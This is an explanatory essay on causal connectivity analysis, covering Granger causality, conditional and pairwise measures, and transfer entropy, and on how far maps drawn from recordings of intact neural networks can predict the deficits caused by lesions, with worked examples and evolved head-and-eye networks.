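# Causal connectivity analysis and the prediction of lesion effects in neural networks

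## What does it mean to predict a lesion from an intact network?

Causal connectivity analysis is a statistical method for mapping which units of a neural network influence which others, using only recordings of the network's activity. Anil Seth proposed the method in *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior* (2005) and illustrated it on simulated networks that steer a model head and eye towards a target. He argued that interactions during behaviour are worth studying without damaging the network that produces them. Seth also reported that the maps can predict the effects of damage, which is surprising because researchers traditionally learn these effects by damaging a network and observing the results.

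### Units, lesions and deficits

A neural network, in an animal or a computer, consists of units that send signals to one another over connections. In a typical artificial network, each unit holds a number. At every time step, the unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds the results, and passes the total through a function that keeps it within bounds. Input units take their values from outside the network, for example from an image of a target. Output units determine what the system does, such as turning the eye to the left. Units in between may also feed back on one another, in which case the network's activity depends partly on its activity a moment ago.

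A lesion removes or silences a unit, an input or a connection. Deep learning researchers call this ablation. The deficit is the resulting loss of performance on a defined task. If the intact network scores *P* and the network without unit *i* scores *P<sub>i</sub>*, the deficit for *i* is *P* − *P<sub>i</sub>*.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a compact network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, varying its wiring over many generations and keeping the better players. The intact network averaged 337 points. A program that picks its moves at random gets 148, so a lesion that reduces the network to random play lowers its score by roughly 189 points, not the whole 337. The researchers then silenced the neurons one at a time and replayed the game, with 512 samples per lesion to average out chance differences between games. Silencing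 either of two input neurons lowered the score sharply, silencing most of the others barely changed it, and silencing either of two other neurons raised it, so a deficit can be negative.

The deficit a lesion causes also depends on the task as well as on the unit removed. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) reviews decades of lesions to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound. Animals with these lesions do very badly at telling a rising tone from a falling one when both sweep through the same frequencies. When the two sweeps overlap only in part, the impairment is mild, because the first and last frequencies are enough to tell them apart. Anyone predicting a deficit has to specify the task and the time since the lesion.

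### Three kinds of connectivity

Structural connectivity is which units physically connect to which, and how strongly. Functional and effective connectivity concern the units' activity. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) defines functional connectivity as statistical dependence between the activities of two systems, whatever produced it. Functional connectivity counts as directed when the analysis uses time order. Effective connectivity is the influence that one system exerts on another, and estimating it requires an explicit model of the mechanism that generates the activity.

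A network of four units is enough to distinguish the three. Suppose the units are wired A → B → C → D. At each step, A takes the value 1 or 0 with equal probability. B copies A one step later, and C copies B one step after that. D switches on only if its input exceeds 1, but the connection from C delivers at most 0.5, so D never switches on.

| Kind of connectivity | Links among A, B, C and D |
|---|---|
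| Structural | A → B, B → C, C → D |
| Effective | A → B, B → C |
| Functional (directed) | A → B, B → C, A → C |

The wire from C to D has no effect. A and C have no wire between them, yet A's value always matches C's two steps later. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* describes this second effect as a "filling in", in which a sparse set of effective connections produces a much denser set of functional ones. Granger causality, the statistic behind Seth's method, tests whether one unit's past helps predict another's future. Despite its name, it measures directed functional connectivity.

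Suppose the network's task is for C to reproduce A's coin tosses two steps late. The intact network is right every time. With B silenced, C stays at 0 and is right half the time, a deficit of 50 percentage points. Silencing D doesn't change accuracy. We could have predicted both results from the wiring diagram, since B connects to C and nothing leads from D back to C. We could also have predicted them from the functional map, which can be drawn from recordings alone.

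### Watching and intervening

The same map fails in a network that keeps the connection from A to B but cuts the one from B to C, with C instead receiving A's signal directly over a connection that takes two steps. We will call this network the fork and the original one the chain. At every step in the fork, C still equals what B was one step earlier, so the recordings of all four units are identical to those from the chain. Any statistic computed from these recordings will show the same link from B to C, but silencing B in the fork leaves C right every time.

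Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes "seeing", written P(y | x), from "doing", written P(y | do(x)) (*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*). If we *see* B at 0, the probability that C is 0 one step later is 1 in both networks. If we *set* B to 0, that probability is still 1 in the chain but ½ in the fork. *When Two Become One* (Chicharro and Ledberg, 2012) explains that intervening on a unit deletes every arrow that points into it in the causal graph. B then no longer follows A, and any dependence between B and C that came only from A disappears. The paper gives the example of two neurons, one of which tends to respond just after the other fires. One may be driving the other, or both may share an input, and the obvious way to find out is to make the earlier neuron fire by injecting current into it.

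The chain and the fork are indistinguishable only because B copies A perfectly. If B makes occasional errors, they pass to C in the chain but not in the fork, and a statistical method can use this variability to tell the two networks apart. The analyst must have recorded all three units, because if A is unrecorded, B helps to predict C in either network. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, raise this problem for most causal interpretations of brain recordings. They note that for any apparent influence, one can construct an unobserved common input that would produce the same data, and that a common input can also hide a real influence. Suppose that neuron A excites neuron B, but that A generally fires a lot and B little in one state of attention, and the reverse in another. An analyst who pools the two states will find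 a negative correlation and may conclude that A suppresses B.

Recording everything does not remove the difficulty altogether. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, simulated simple systems with two stable states, whose activity *x* follows

d*x* = [−(*ax*³ − *cx* − *d*) + *bu*] d*t* + *σ* d*W*,

where *u* is an input that the experimenter controls, *b* is the system's sensitivity to it, and the last term is random noise. While nobody applies the input, *u* is zero and *b* drops out of the equation. Two systems that differ only in *b* can then produce exactly the same passive recordings and respond quite differently to a push. A lesion is a different sort of push, but I see no way around the parallel: a recording of an intact network contains no stretch in which one unit is held silent while the rest carry on.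 There is a general result behind such examples. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of causal models, meaning a negligible one in the topological sense.

A link inferred from recordings of an intact network is a hypothesis about what would happen if part of the network were removed. The hypothesis may be good, but that depends on assumptions that can't be checked from the recordings and have to be tested with a lesion.

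### What a prediction has to contain

The prediction is a ranking. The analyst records the intact network, computes a score for each input to the output of interest, and lists the inputs from largest to smallest expected deficit. The analyst must finalize the list before anyone lesions an input. The experimenter then lesions each input in turn, restoring the network in between, and ranks the inputs again by measured deficit.

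A standard way to compare the two lists is Spearman's rank correlation, *ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/[*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *n* is the number of inputs and *d* is the difference between an input's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose a method ranks five inputs correctly except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Then Σ*d*² is 4 and *ρ* is 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders of five inputs, eight score 0.8 or more, so a random guess does at least this well one time in 15. A network this small is therefore a weak test of a method unless the test is repeated on many such networks.

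Results like those from the Space Invaders network cause two further problems. First, when most lesions have almost no effect, the order among the harmless units is largely noise, so the method should be judged on whether it finds the few units whose removal impairs performance. Second, a score that reflects only the strength of a link cannot identify units whose removal improves performance.

A prediction method should also beat simple baselines, not just chance. Anyone with access to the network could rank the inputs by their activity or by the weight of their connections to the output, and a method that takes more work should do better than that. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) silenced nodes in many combinations in a small recurrent network trained to continue a chaotic signal,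 and compared each node's contribution to the output with its activity. Activity was a poor guide to contribution. One node contributed a great deal even though its activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007. Output weights seemed a better guide. The node with the largest weight contributed a lot despite little activity, the node with the smallest weight contributed little despite high activity, and the pattern held across 50 runs with different random seeds. A method that only matched the output weights would still be useful in an animal, where the weights are usually unknown, but it would add little in a simulated network, where they can be read directly.

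A third simple predictor is how closely a unit's activity tracks something relevant to the task. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) includes tests of this kind. The researchers ranked neurons by how well their activity correlated with location and inactivated them in successive blocks of eight. In a related test, they scaled the activity of neurons chosen by rank or at random. Such correlations may sometimes mislead. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work on human vision in which researchers could read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised what they saw.

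A result from genetics shows why predictions need to be compared with simple baselines. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on predicting how a cell's gene activity changes when one or two genes are altered, and none beat deliberately simple baselines. A later review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the question still open because the large models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks. The review recommends choosing the measure according to the intended use. For lesions, that might mean deciding in advance whether the aim is to find the single most damaging input or to rank all the inputs correctly.

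### Why predict, and why start with simulations

The main reason to predict a lesion's effects instead of just making the lesion is that a lesion in an animal changes more than its target. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) removed the primary visual cortex in seven mice trained to detect faint patterns. Performance dropped the next day, then recovered substantially, though not fully, over the following week. Meanwhile, the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain, lost many neurons on the lesioned side. The lasting part of the deficit might come from the missing cortex or from the loss of neurons in the thalamus, and the lesion alone is not enough to tell which. The experiment is also slow, and nobody can restore the tissue to try a different lesion in the same animal.

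Reversible methods help but have their own drawbacks. Drugs and cooling can spread beyond the target, as Slonina and colleagues note, and light meant to silence neurons may only reduce or disturb their activity. A reliable ranking from intact recordings would at least help experimenters choose where to use their few interventions.

To find out whether a ranking is reliable, though, someone has to carry out all the lesions, including those predicted to be harmless. This is practical in a simulated network, where the experimenter can record every unit without measurement noise, silence any of them, and restore the original by reloading a file. The simulation is also a ground-truth network, meaning that its connections are known and inferences can be checked against them. In *Granger causality revisited*, Friston, Bastos and colleagues (2014) simulated two brain sources with a connection in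 one direction only, so any influence found in the other direction was an error. Granger measures recovered the true direction when measurement noise was low but became unreliable when it was higher.

Simulation also lets the experimenter control how the rest of the network adapts. Fakhar and Hilgetag kept all weights fixed during their lesions, which rules out the relearning that complicates work with animals. The surviving units can still behave differently when their inputs change. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on language models in which later components partly made up for the loss of attention heads, the parts that carry information between positions in a text. How much they made up for it varied with the input.

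If a method cannot rank lesions under these conditions, there is little reason to expect it to do so in a brain. Even a method that succeeds may fail there because, as Mehler and Kording stress, recordings cover a few hundred neurons and miss nearly all the others that drive those neurons.

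## How does causal connectivity analysis find the inputs that drive an output?

Causal connectivity analysis builds on a 1956 proposal by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that one time series influences another if knowing the first improves predictions of the second. Ding, Chen and Bressler note in *Granger Causality* that Wiener offered no practical way to apply the idea. The economist Clive Granger supplied one in 1969 by making the predictions with linear regression. X influences Y if adding X's past to a regression that predicts Y from its own past reduces the variance of the prediction error. The direction of influence comes from time order, since Granger took it as an axiom that the future can't cause the past.

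John Geweke, also an economist, developed the mathematics from 1982. He showed that the total dependence between two series is the sum of the influence in each direction and an instantaneous part that has no direction. He also split the influence by frequency and extended the measure to cases involving other series. In 2005, Seth computed these influences among all the units of a neural network and studied the result as a graph.

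### Recording and preparing the data

The analyst first records every unit at the same time steps. The recording should have many more time steps than the network has units, because the number of coefficients in the statistical model grows quickly with the number of units. With *n* units and *p* past steps, each unit's equation has *np* coefficients, so a network of 32 units with four past steps needs 128 coefficients per unit, or 4,096 in all.

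Seth (2011) recommends subtracting the best-fitting straight line and the mean from each series in *Granger Causal Connectivity Analysis*, the manual for his free Matlab toolbox. Each series must then be covariance stationary, meaning that its mean is constant and the covariance between its values at two moments depends only on the time between them (Cekic, Grandjean and Renaud, *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience*). This is necessary because a single set of coefficients has to describe the whole recording.

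The toolbox has two tests for stationarity. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test checks for evidence against the assumption that a series drifts like a random walk. The Kwiatkowski–Phillips–Schmidt–Shin (KPSS) test starts from the opposite assumption, that the series is stationary, so the two can give conflicting results. If a series does drift, the analyst can replace each value with its change since the previous step, although the results then concern changes in activity. Another option is to analyse short overlapping windows. Filtering the data to a frequency band is riskier. When Seth filtered a demonstration data set to a band around its main rhythm, the inferred links changed drastically.

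The next choice is *p*, the number of past steps, also called the model order. If *p* is too small, the model misses slow influences. If it is too large, the analyst has to estimate many useless coefficients from the same data. Someone who built the network may know how long signals take to cross it, which helps in choosing *p*. Otherwise, analysts usually use the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which balance goodness of fit against the number of coefficients. The two criteria can select different values. In *Emergence of the Affect from the Variation in the Whole-Brain Flow*, a study of electrical recordings from the scalp, AIC selected 12 steps for every participant, while BIC gave inconsistent results that averaged 5.7. Seth advises checking that the results hold up when *p* changes.

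### Fitting the model twice

The analyst now fits a vector autoregressive model, which predicts each unit from a weighted sum of the last *p* values of all the units, including its own:

*x<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>*(*k*) *x<sub>j</sub>*(*t* − *k*) + *e<sub>i</sub>*(*t*).

Here *j* runs over the units, *k* runs from 1 to *p*, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the prediction error. Ordinary least squares finds the coefficients *a<sub>ij</sub>*(*k*) that minimize the errors.

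To measure the influence of unit *j* on unit *i*, the analyst deletes *j*'s past from the equation for *i* and fits the remaining coefficients again. This is the restricted model. The Granger causality from *j* to *i* is

*F* = ln(restricted error variance / full error variance).

*F* is 0 if *j*'s past adds nothing and ln 2, or about 0.69, if leaving it out doubles the error variance. It can't be negative, because the full model fits at least as well as the restricted one, which is the same model with *j*'s weights set to zero. The analyst repeats the calculation for every ordered pair of units, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) values.

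Refitting the model without *j* changes the other coefficients to compensate for its absence as far as possible. This matters for lesions because the connections in a lesioned network don't change in this way unless the network relearns.

### Pairwise and conditional analysis

The restricted and full models above contain the past of every recorded unit, which makes the measure conditional. A pairwise analysis uses only the two units of interest. The two can give quite different graphs, as a noisy version of the chain from the previous section shows. Suppose that A is white noise of variance 1, meaning that each value is independent of the ones before. B equals A's previous value plus its own noise of variance 1, and C equals B's previous value plus noise of variance 1. With two past steps in the model, the values of *F* are:

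| Link | Pairwise *F* | Conditional *F* |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | ln 2 = 0.693 | ln 2 = 0.693 |
| B → C | ln 3 = 1.099 | ln 2 = 0.693 |
| A → C | ln 1.5 = 0.405 | 0 |

The pairwise analysis produces a link from A to C, although A influences C only through B. In the conditional analysis the link disappears, because A's past doesn't improve the prediction of C once B's past is in the model. The value for B → C also falls, since A's past already predicts half of the variance that B passes on.

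Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, quote an identity of Geweke's that connects the two columns. The conditional *F* from B to C, given A, equals the *F* to C from A and B together minus the *F* to C from A alone. In the chain, this is ln 3 − ln 1.5 = ln 2.

Common inputs cause similar trouble for pairwise analysis. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derives exact results for several simple network shapes, using information measures closely related to *F*. For tree-shaped networks, analysis without appropriate conditioning produces many false links.

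Conditional analysis is therefore the natural choice for finding units that act directly on an output. But removing a unit that scores zero can still affect the output through other units. In the noisy chain, silencing A would remove half of C's signal, and the conditional graph shows this only if we follow the path from A through B.

Conditional analysis fails on the original chain, in which B copies A without error. The past of either unit predicts C perfectly, so *F* is the logarithm of zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Seth's toolbox reports a "rank deficient" regression in such cases, and the manual suggests adding a little noise to each variable. The regression can then be solved, but noise added after the recording can't show whether A or B drives C.

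### Testing the links

In a finite recording, *F* comes out slightly above zero even between unconnected units, because extra coefficients always improve the fit a little. The analyst therefore tests each link. For two series, Cekic and colleagues give the test statistic as

[(*R<sub>r</sub>* − *R<sub>f</sub>*) / *p*] / [*R<sub>f</sub>* / (*T* − 2*p* − 1)],

where *R<sub>r</sub>* and *R<sub>f</sub>* are the sums of squared errors of the restricted and full models and *T* is the number of observations. With *n* series in both models, 2*p* becomes *np*. If there is no link, the statistic approximately follows an F distribution, a standard distribution that shares its letter with Granger's measure but is a different thing.

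A network of five units has 20 possible links, so testing each at the 1% level would produce at least one false link in about a fifth of networks that have no real links. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0005. A less strict alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported links that are false.

A link can be statistically significant but weak. When there is no link and the recording is long, *T* times the estimated *F* follows a chi-squared distribution with *p* degrees of freedom. With *p* = 1 past step and *T* = 100,000 observations, an *F* of 0.0002 is significant even at the 0.0005 level, although the input reduces the error variance by only 0.02%. Lesion predictions should therefore use the test to select links and the size of *F* to rank them.

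The analyst also has to check the model. Seth's toolbox checks that the model's errors contain no pattern over time. It also generates artificial data from the fitted model and measures how much of the real data's correlation structure the artificial data reproduce. Seth considers it a cause for concern if that figure is below 80%, or if the model explains less than 30% of the variance.

The toolbox demonstration applies all these steps to five simulated series whose connections are known. Unit 1 drives units 2, 3 and 4, and units 4 and 5 drive each other. The ADF test flagged unit 1 as non-stationary, but the KPSS test passed all five series and the analysis went ahead. BIC selected two past steps and AIC selected three, and the demonstration used three. The model reproduced 90% of the correlation structure. After Bonferroni correction, the method found the five true links and no others.

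The example uses five series from a simple simulation, which is a favourable case. Other networks produce more false and missed links, but the example is still a useful check that the software works. Seth later announced a completely rewritten toolbox, made with Lionel Barnett, in *new MATLAB toolbox for Granger causality analysis*.

### Reading the graph

Each significant link becomes an arrow, usually with a width that reflects *F*. Two summary numbers describe the resulting graph. If *L* is the number of significant links, then

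causal density = *L* / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

causal flow of unit *i* = (links out of *i*) − (links into *i*).

A weighted form of causal density uses the average *F* over all possible links. A unit with a strongly positive flow is a causal source, and one with a strongly negative flow is a causal sink. In the demonstration, the density is 5/20 = 0.25. Unit 1 is a source with a flow of +3, units 2, 3 and 4 are sinks with flows of −1 each, and unit 5 has a flow of 0.

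These numbers are good for comparing whole networks. In *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior*, the networks that supported richer behaviour had a higher causal density and a stronger flow from sensory inputs to motor outputs. *Whole-brain causal discovery using fMRI* applied causal flow to brain scans, using a different algorithm to build its graphs. In people at rest, the strongest sources were among areas involved in attention, and the strongest sinks were in the visual areas.

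Causal flow is less useful for predicting a lesion's effect, because it measures the difference between a unit's outgoing and incoming causal influence across the whole network, not the unit's effect on a chosen output. Unit 5 in the demonstration has a flow of zero, yet it is one of only two units that drive unit 4. A unit with a high positive flow might have no path to the output.

To find the inputs that drive an output, the analyst reads that output's row in the table of *F* values, where columns are driving units and rows are driven units. The analyst removes the non-significant entries and sorts the rest by *F* to get the predicted ranking of inputs. Each remaining entry is a causal projection onto the output. If unit 4 were the output in the demonstration, the list would contain units 1 and 5. A causal projection may not match a physical connection, because it depends on how much a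 signal varies during the recorded behaviour as well as on the wiring.

Some tasks have several outputs, such as one unit that turns the eye and another that turns the head. The analyst can rank the inputs for each output separately or for the outputs as a group. For a group, Barrett and colleagues recommend Geweke's version of *F*, which replaces the error variance with the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix. The determinant measures the volume over which the errors spread. This version of *F* stays the same if the analyst re-expresses the outputs as different linear combinations, such as the sum and difference of the two turning signals.

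A larger network may have too many interactions for a list of inputs to be informative. Seth and Edelman's *Distinguishing causal interactions in neural populations* starts from a chosen output and looks for its "causal core", the set of interactions between neurons that are causally significant for that output. They applied this method to Darwin X, a robot that learned to find its way around a real environment using a simulated hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. The method requires extensive knowledge of the network's connections and activity, which a simulation can provide.

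### When *F* gives the exact deficit

In one simple case, *F* predicts the effect of a lesion exactly. Let the inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> be independent white noise of variance 1, and let the output be

*y*(*t*) = *x*<sub>1</sub>(*t* − 1) + 0.5 *x*<sub>2</sub>(*t* − 1) + noise of variance 1.

The full model recovers the two weights, so its only error is the noise, which has variance 1. Leaving out *x*<sub>1</sub> adds the missing signal to the error and raises the variance to 2. Leaving out *x*<sub>2</sub> instead gives a variance of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. Past values of *y* don't help in either case, because the values of *y* are independent of one another.

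Now suppose the network's task is to produce the noise-free output, *x*<sub>1</sub>(*t* − 1) + 0.5 *x*<sub>2</sub>(*t* − 1). The intact network has a mean squared error of 1 because of the noise. Silencing an input by holding it at 0 removes its contribution from *y* but not from the target.

| | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance without the input's past | 2 | 1.25 |
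| *F* | ln 2 = 0.693 | ln 1.25 = 0.223 |
| Mean squared error after silencing | 2 | 1.25 |
| Deficit (rise in mean squared error) | 1 | 0.25 |

The deficit equals the noise variance times (e<sup>*F*</sup> − 1), which gives 1 × (2 − 1) = 1 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 1 × (1.25 − 1) = 0.25 for *x*<sub>2</sub>. Since the noise variance is the same for all inputs to *y*, ranking them by *F* also ranks them by deficit, even if the variance is unknown. This ranking can fail across different outputs, because a small *F* onto a noisy output can represent a larger deficit than a large *F* onto a less noisy one.

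The match is exact because the refitted model and the lesioned network make the same error. Removing *x*<sub>1</sub> from the regression leaves the weight on *x*<sub>2</sub> at 0.5, since *x*<sub>2</sub> contains no information about *x*<sub>1</sub>. If the inputs were correlated, the weight on *x*<sub>2</sub> would change to include part of the influence of *x*<sub>1</sub>.

Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, worked out how much difference this makes in linear systems. For a single input and one past step, their result is

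e<sup>*F*</sup> − 1 = (*w*²*s*² / *σ*²)(1 − *R*²),

where *w* is the weight of the input's connection, *s*² is the input's variance, *σ*² is the noise variance, and *R*² is the share of the input's variance that the other variables in the model can predict. The first bracket measures how strongly the output responds to the input. If *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> had a correlation of 0.9, *R*² would be 0.81 and the formula would give 0.19 for *x*<sub>1</sub>, though silencing it would still raise the error by 1.

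Real recordings can have correlations this strong. Cattafesta and colleagues analysed brain scans of ten people at rest, with 80 regions each. The Granger measure *F* was 39% below the response in their fitted model when they conditioned only on the receiving region, and 73% below when they also conditioned on all the other regions. So the conditioning that removes indirect links also makes *F* a worse estimate of how much an output responds to an input.

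For *F* to give the exact deficit in the example, all of the following have to hold:

- The inputs are independent of each other and of their own past.
- The output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so that the effect of one input doesn't depend on the value of another.
- The model includes the right past steps, the recording covers every input without measurement error, and it is long enough for the estimates to be accurate.
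- The noise in the output is independent of the inputs, isn't zero, and stays the same after the lesion.
- Silencing one input changes nothing else. There is no connection from *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>2</sub>, no feedback from *y* to either, and no relearning.
- Silencing holds the input at its average value. Because the analyst subtracts the mean before fitting, *F* contains no trace of it. If *x*<sub>2</sub> had a mean of 2 instead of 0, *F* would still be 0.223, but holding *x*<sub>2</sub> at 0 would raise the error by 0.5² × (1 + 2²) = 1.25. That is more than the loss from silencing *x*<sub>1</sub>, so the ranking would be wrong.
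- The task score is the squared error of this output, and all of the output's signal is useful. If the task were to reproduce only the contribution of *x*<sub>2</sub>, silencing *x*<sub>1</sub> would improve performance.

A network that steers a moving eye violates several of these conditions, because each movement changes the network's next input. Some violations can make the exact values wrong but leave the ranking correct.

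### Transfer entropy

The second condition on the list, that the output is a weighted sum, is a limitation of linear regression and not of Wiener's idea. Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, replaces prediction error with uncertainty. If *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, then the transfer entropy from X to Y given the other units Z is

*T* = *H*(Y | past of Y and Z) − *H*(Y | past of X, Y and Z).

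The conditional transfer entropy from X to Y given Z is the amount by which X's past reduces the uncertainty about Y's next value when the pasts of Y and Z are already known. The definition doesn't require the relationship to be linear or the data to have any particular distribution.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the two measures coincide when all the variables follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the multivariable form of the bell curve. The key step is short. A Gaussian variable with variance *v* has an entropy of ½ ln(2π*ev*). Each of the two entropies in the definition of *T* therefore depends only on a prediction error variance, and subtracting one from the other cancels everything else:

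*T* = ½ ln(restricted error variance / full error variance) = *F* / 2.

*T* is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If the noise in the two-input example is Gaussian, the transfer entropy is 0.347 nats from *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0.112 nats from *x*<sub>2</sub>. Dividing by ln 2 converts these to 0.5 and 0.16 bits. Transfer entropy ranks the inputs in the same order as before and adds nothing to what the regression found.

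For other distributions the two measures can disagree. Suppose *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are independent coin tosses with values +1 and −1, and the output is their product one step later. Neither input has a linear relationship with the output, so *F* is zero for both. But once *x*<sub>2</sub> is known, *x*<sub>1</sub> determines the output, so the conditional transfer entropy is ln 2, or one bit. Silencing either input would hold the output at 0, so both are essential, but the linear analysis would miss them. Barnett and colleagues note that a nonzero *F* always implies a nonzero transfer entropy.

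Transfer entropy needs more data than regression because it requires estimating an entire probability distribution instead of a few coefficients. For two series with *p* past steps, this distribution has 2*p* + 1 dimensions, and the number of observations needed grows exponentially with the dimension, according to Cekic and colleagues. Schreiber suggested using a single past step for this reason. Conditioning on dozens of other units makes the problem far worse. Significance is also harder to judge. Barnett and colleagues knew of no general result for the distribution of estimated transfer entropy, while the distribution for *F* is well established. For a simulated network with many units and smooth activity, the linear method may be the only practical one, even though the network is nonlinear.

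### Spikes and calcium imaging

The regression needs a number for each unit at every time step. Most artificial networks provide this, but many neurons in the brain communicate through spikes, which are brief electrical pulses with gaps between them. Seth's manual suggests replacing each spike with half of a bell curve that starts at the spike and then fades. A whole bell curve would begin to rise before the spike, so earlier values would contain information about a later event, which would undermine any test based on time order.

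The analyst can instead model the spikes directly as a point process. The model uses the recent spikes of all the neurons to predict the probability that a given neuron will fire in each short interval. The analyst fits the model with and without one neuron's past spikes and compares how probable the observed spikes are under each version. This keeps the logic of Granger's comparison but replaces the error variance with a measure that suits discrete events.

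Calcium enters a neuron when it fires. In calcium imaging, researchers use molecules that light up in response to this calcium, so a microscope can follow large groups of neurons in a living animal. The method adds another difficulty because the signal is noisy and changes much more slowly than the spikes that cause it. Researchers can estimate the spikes first and then compute Granger causality from the estimates, but any errors in the estimates carry over into the result.

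In the 2026 preprint *Granger Sensori-Behavioral Taxonomy of Neuronal Ensemble Activity from Two-Photon Calcium Imaging Data*, Khosravi, Francis and colleagues instead infer the links directly from the images. Their model treats the spikes as a hidden process that generates the observed light. It estimates Granger links between neurons, from sounds to neurons, and from neurons to behaviour within one framework. Including the sounds is important because they are a common input to many of the neurons.

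In simulations, the method performed significantly better than existing techniques. Khosravi and colleagues then applied it to the auditory cortex of mice that either listened passively or had to tell tones apart. They found groups of neurons that differed in how they related to the sounds and to the animal's behaviour. The links between neurons also differed between correct and incorrect responses.

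In an animal, the links from neurons to behaviour are the closest equivalent to causal projections onto an output. An experimenter could rank neurons by these links and test the ranking by silencing the neurons.

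## What did lesion tests in evolved networks show?

Lesion tests in evolved networks offer some support for causal connectivity analysis, but how much is unclear. In *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior*, Seth reports that an intact network's causal graph can predict the functional consequences of lesions. The abstract gives no success rate and no indication of whether the wiring diagram would have predicted the same deficits. How far the result extends to other networks depends on the task, how Seth scored it and the kind of link the method can detect.

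### A simulated head and eye

The networks controlled a simulated head and eye to keep the gaze on a target. The model came from an earlier paper, *Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks* (Seth and Edelman, 2004). Seth and Edelman produced the networks with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the networks and keeps the better ones. Because the final wiring isn't designed, nobody knows in advance which inputs a network relies on. This makes evolved networks a fairer test of a prediction method than networks built by hand to have an obvious answer.

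The 2004 study used neural complexity, a measure that is high when small groups of units behave fairly independently but the network as a whole is still integrated. Seth and Edelman found that it could be selectively sensitive to the activity underlying rich adaptive behaviour. But neural complexity is a single number for a whole network and has no direction, so an experimenter can't use it to choose which input to remove. Causal connectivity analysis, which Seth applied to the same kind of model a year later, gives a separate value for each input and output.

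The simulated environment was a square plane, 100 units on a side, with opposite edges joined so that anything leaving on the left came back on the right. The evolutionary algorithm scored each network by

fitness = *t* + 0.25(35 − *d*),

where *t* is the proportion of time the gaze was on the target and *d* is the average distance between where the head pointed and where the eye pointed. The second term rewards a network for turning the head along with the eye. If head and gaze wandered independently over the plane, they would be about 38 units apart on average, and this term would be close to zero. Perfect alignment earns 8.75.

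A lesion could therefore lower fitness without affecting fixation. Depending on how *t* is scaled, it could also ruin fixation but barely change fitness. If *t* runs from 0 to 1, a perfect network that lost the target completely after a lesion but kept its head and gaze aligned would drop in fitness from 9.75 to 8.75, or about 10%. If *t* is a percentage, the same network's fitness would drop from 108.75 to 8.75, or 92%. Anyone repeating the experiment should report the two terms separately.

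Seth's statistical model of the activity had 32 variables and used four past time steps. Its mean adjusted R² was 0.9, so it explained about 90% of the variance after correcting for the number of coefficients, and its errors showed no pattern over time. This is a very good fit by the standards in Seth's later manual. But it doesn't show that the units strongly influence one another, because a unit that keeps 95% of its value from each step to the next, and otherwise receives only random noise, also has an R² of 0.9.

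### Simple and rich environments

The networks that supported richer behaviour had a higher causal density and a stronger flow from inputs to outputs. Their causal sources and sinks were also arranged differently from those of networks with simpler behaviour. This suggests that networks adapted to a demanding environment rely more on sensory input. If so, removing an input should impair their behaviour more.

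There is another possible explanation, which is that the environment changes *F* even when the network stays the same. Consider a much simpler eye than Seth's, which moves along a line. At each step, a visual input reports the distance from the gaze to the target, and a motor unit moves the eye by exactly that distance plus random noise of variance 1. The target either stays still or takes a random step of variance 1 each time. Using four past steps, as Seth did, the results are:

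| | Still target | Moving target |
|---|---|---|
| *F* from visual input to motor unit | ln 1.2 = 0.18 | ln 2.62 = 0.96 |
| Mean squared distance from target, intact | 1 | 2 |
| Mean squared distance 100 steps after silencing the input | 100 | 200 |

(The last row assumes that the eye was exactly on target when the lesion occurred.)

The wiring is identical in both columns, but *F* is five times as large when the target moves. When the target is still, the visual input carries only errors caused by the motor unit's own noise. The motor unit's past already contains much of that information, so the visual input adds little to the prediction, and *F* would fall towards zero if the prediction used more past steps. But the eye can't correct its errors without the visual input, so its gaze drifts away. The lesion makes the squared error 100 times larger in both environments.

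A stronger flow from inputs to outputs in a rich environment could reflect a difference between the networks, the environments, or both. Recording every evolved network in both environments would separate these effects. If the networks still differ when recorded in the same environment, evolution has changed how they use their inputs. If the difference appears only when the environment changes, it may be only because the inputs received more information from the target.

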